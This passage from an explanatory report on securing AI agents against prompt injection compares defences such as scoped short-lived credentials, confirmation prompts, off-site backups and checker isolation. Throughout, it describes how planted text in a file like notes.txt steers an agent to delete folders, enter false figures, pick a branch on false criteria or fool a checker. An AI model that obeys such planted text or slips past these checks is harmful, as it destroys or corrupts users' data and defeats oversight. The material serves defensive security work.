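A check can fail, so it helps to limit the harm the agent's credentials allow. For the deletion request, the ideal permission would let the agent read notes.txt and delete "tmp", and would expire a few minutes later. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

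Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a prototype that works this way. A user who is allowed to read and delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The system verifies the user's identity and locks the request, with a time limit. Every action the agent takes must then pass two checks, one against the locked request and one against company policy.

| What the agent tries to do | Matches the request? | Allowed by policy? | Result |
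| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sales report | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Delete the sales report | No | Not needed | Blocked |
| Read another team's private report | Perhaps | No | Blocked |

The agent can therefore do less than the user, and it never approves its own action. Oracle reports no measurements, but if each check missed 5% of harmful actions and their errors were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. In practice, both checks would sometimes miss the same action. For example, a vague request such as "tidy up the storage" could get the deletion of client files past the first check, and a policy that lets the agent manage those files would let it past the second.

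Short-lived credentials also limit what an attacker can do after stealing one. The person who published the unauthorised version of Cline used a token that had probably leaked about two weeks earlier. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

### Confirmation the agent can't skip

Before an irreversible action, the system can ask a person to confirm it. The request has to come from the tool, the service or the program around the model, because telling the agent to ask first isn't enough, as Yue found.

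People stop reading prompts that appear too often, so the system should save them for the actions that matter most. Tallam and Miller propose three levels for CaMeL:

- Reading public or internally open data needs only a basic check of where the values came from.
- Changes within the user's own workspace need a quick confirmation if any value is untrusted.
- Irreversible or externally visible acts, such as sending an email or transferring money, need full checks and approval through more than one factor, such as a password and a code from a phone.

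Permanently deleting "records" would be at the third level. Tallam and Miller haven't tested the scheme on agents.

A confirmation prompt that reads only "Delete folder?" gives the user too little information to judge the deletion. A better prompt would include the full path, the number of files, and a note that the name "records" came from notes.txt and not from the user. CaMeL's labels already record where such values came from. The program, not the agent, should write the prompt, because a steered agent could describe the deletion as routine cleaning.

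CapLite asks the user whenever a write needs a target that the request doesn't state. In Xu and colleagues' tests nobody was there to answer, so every such question counted as a failure. These cases made up 8–12% of the failures, and some of them might have succeeded if a real user had answered.

### Copies the agent can't reach

Backups are the last protection against deletion, and they work only if the agent's credentials can't delete them too. Off-site copies met this condition at PocketOS and saved its data.

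A delay before permanent deletion offers similar protection. If the file system keeps "records" for 48 hours after the call, a user who notices in time can cancel the deletion. The agent must not be able to empty the trash or shorten the delay, because an attacker could then use planted text to direct it to do either after the deletion.

The owner loses whatever changed since the last good copy. With hourly backups this is at most an hour of work.

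Changes that go unnoticed are harder to recover from. Suppose a steered agent alters a few figures in a company's records and nobody notices for six weeks. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, every remaining copy contains the false figures. Keeping a few much older copies would help, but someone would still have to work out which figures were wrong. Backups also can't undo a sent email, a payment or the theft of data.

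### When the target has to come from the content

Suppose the user had written, "Delete the folders that notes.txt lists as temporary." The agent then has to take the folder names from notes.txt, so an attacker who can edit that file can add the "records" folder to the list.

PlanGuard's planner can predict that the agent will delete something, but not which folders. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit, giving the example of "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can't know the right amount or recipient. CapLite would ask the user about each folder. CaMeL can write a program that deletes every folder on the list, but without a policy that refuses names from the notes or asks the user about them, the program would delete "records".

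Sometimes the plan depends on what the agent finds. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a program before it had any results. Some tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent could have added the step, but CaMeL couldn't change its program. In other cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

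AgentSys and AgentVisor handle such tasks more easily because their agents can choose the next step after seeing a result. This also gives planted text more influence over that step. Neither approach avoids the trade-off, since any mechanism that lets genuine notes change the plan may also let planted ones change it.

### When the harmful act fits the task

A steered agent can do harm using only actions the user requested. If the user asks an agent to correct the figures in a file, and planted text supplies false ones, the agent edits the right file with the right tool but enters the false figures. Argus excludes such attacks from its guarantees. CapLite would let the agent write the false figures if the tool treats a file's contents as free text.

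False criteria are even harder to catch, because they can leave the sequence of actions unchanged. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete "tmp" if the notes say the release is finished. An attacker has changed the notes to say it is, but the release isn't finished and the team still needs files in "tmp". The deletion is in PlanGuard's plan, the user named the folder, and Argus has granted the right to delete it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose which existing branch of CaMeL's program runs, but can't add a step to the program.

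The agent's final answer has the same weakness. One attack goal in AgentDojo is only to get a particular sentence into the reply, and Xu and colleagues state that CapLite doesn't defend against it. In the urgent-email example, CapLite would stop the agent from marking the contract email as read unless the user had asked for that, but the agent could still leave the contract out of its summary.

### When the checker reads the planted text

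A checker that reads the notes could tell whether they really list "records" as temporary. But the attacker may have written that part, and might also have added text aimed at the checker.

*AgentVisor* compared its checker with a simpler one that lacked this isolation. Because it read more, the simpler checker had trouble separating the user's task from the attacker's under the adaptive attack, and it blocked a lot of legitimate work. Agents completed 53.95% of their tasks with the simpler checker and 86.85% with AgentVisor.

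Hiding the raw content reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Argus's auditing model still receives file paths and command arguments, which an attacker may be able to influence. The model is prompted to treat any instruction there as a sign of an attack, but this defence depends on the model following its prompt. It might also miss a false claim in a file name, because the claim wouldn't look like an instruction.

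A checker can sometimes get its facts from a source other than the notes. Before allowing the deletion of "records", it could look up whether any program had opened the folder that week. Before allowing the deletion of "tmp", it could check in the release system whether the release was finished. An attacker who can write only to the notes can't change the result of either check. Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter for each kind of action and where to find them. This is feasible for deleting a folder but much harder for judging which emails are urgent.
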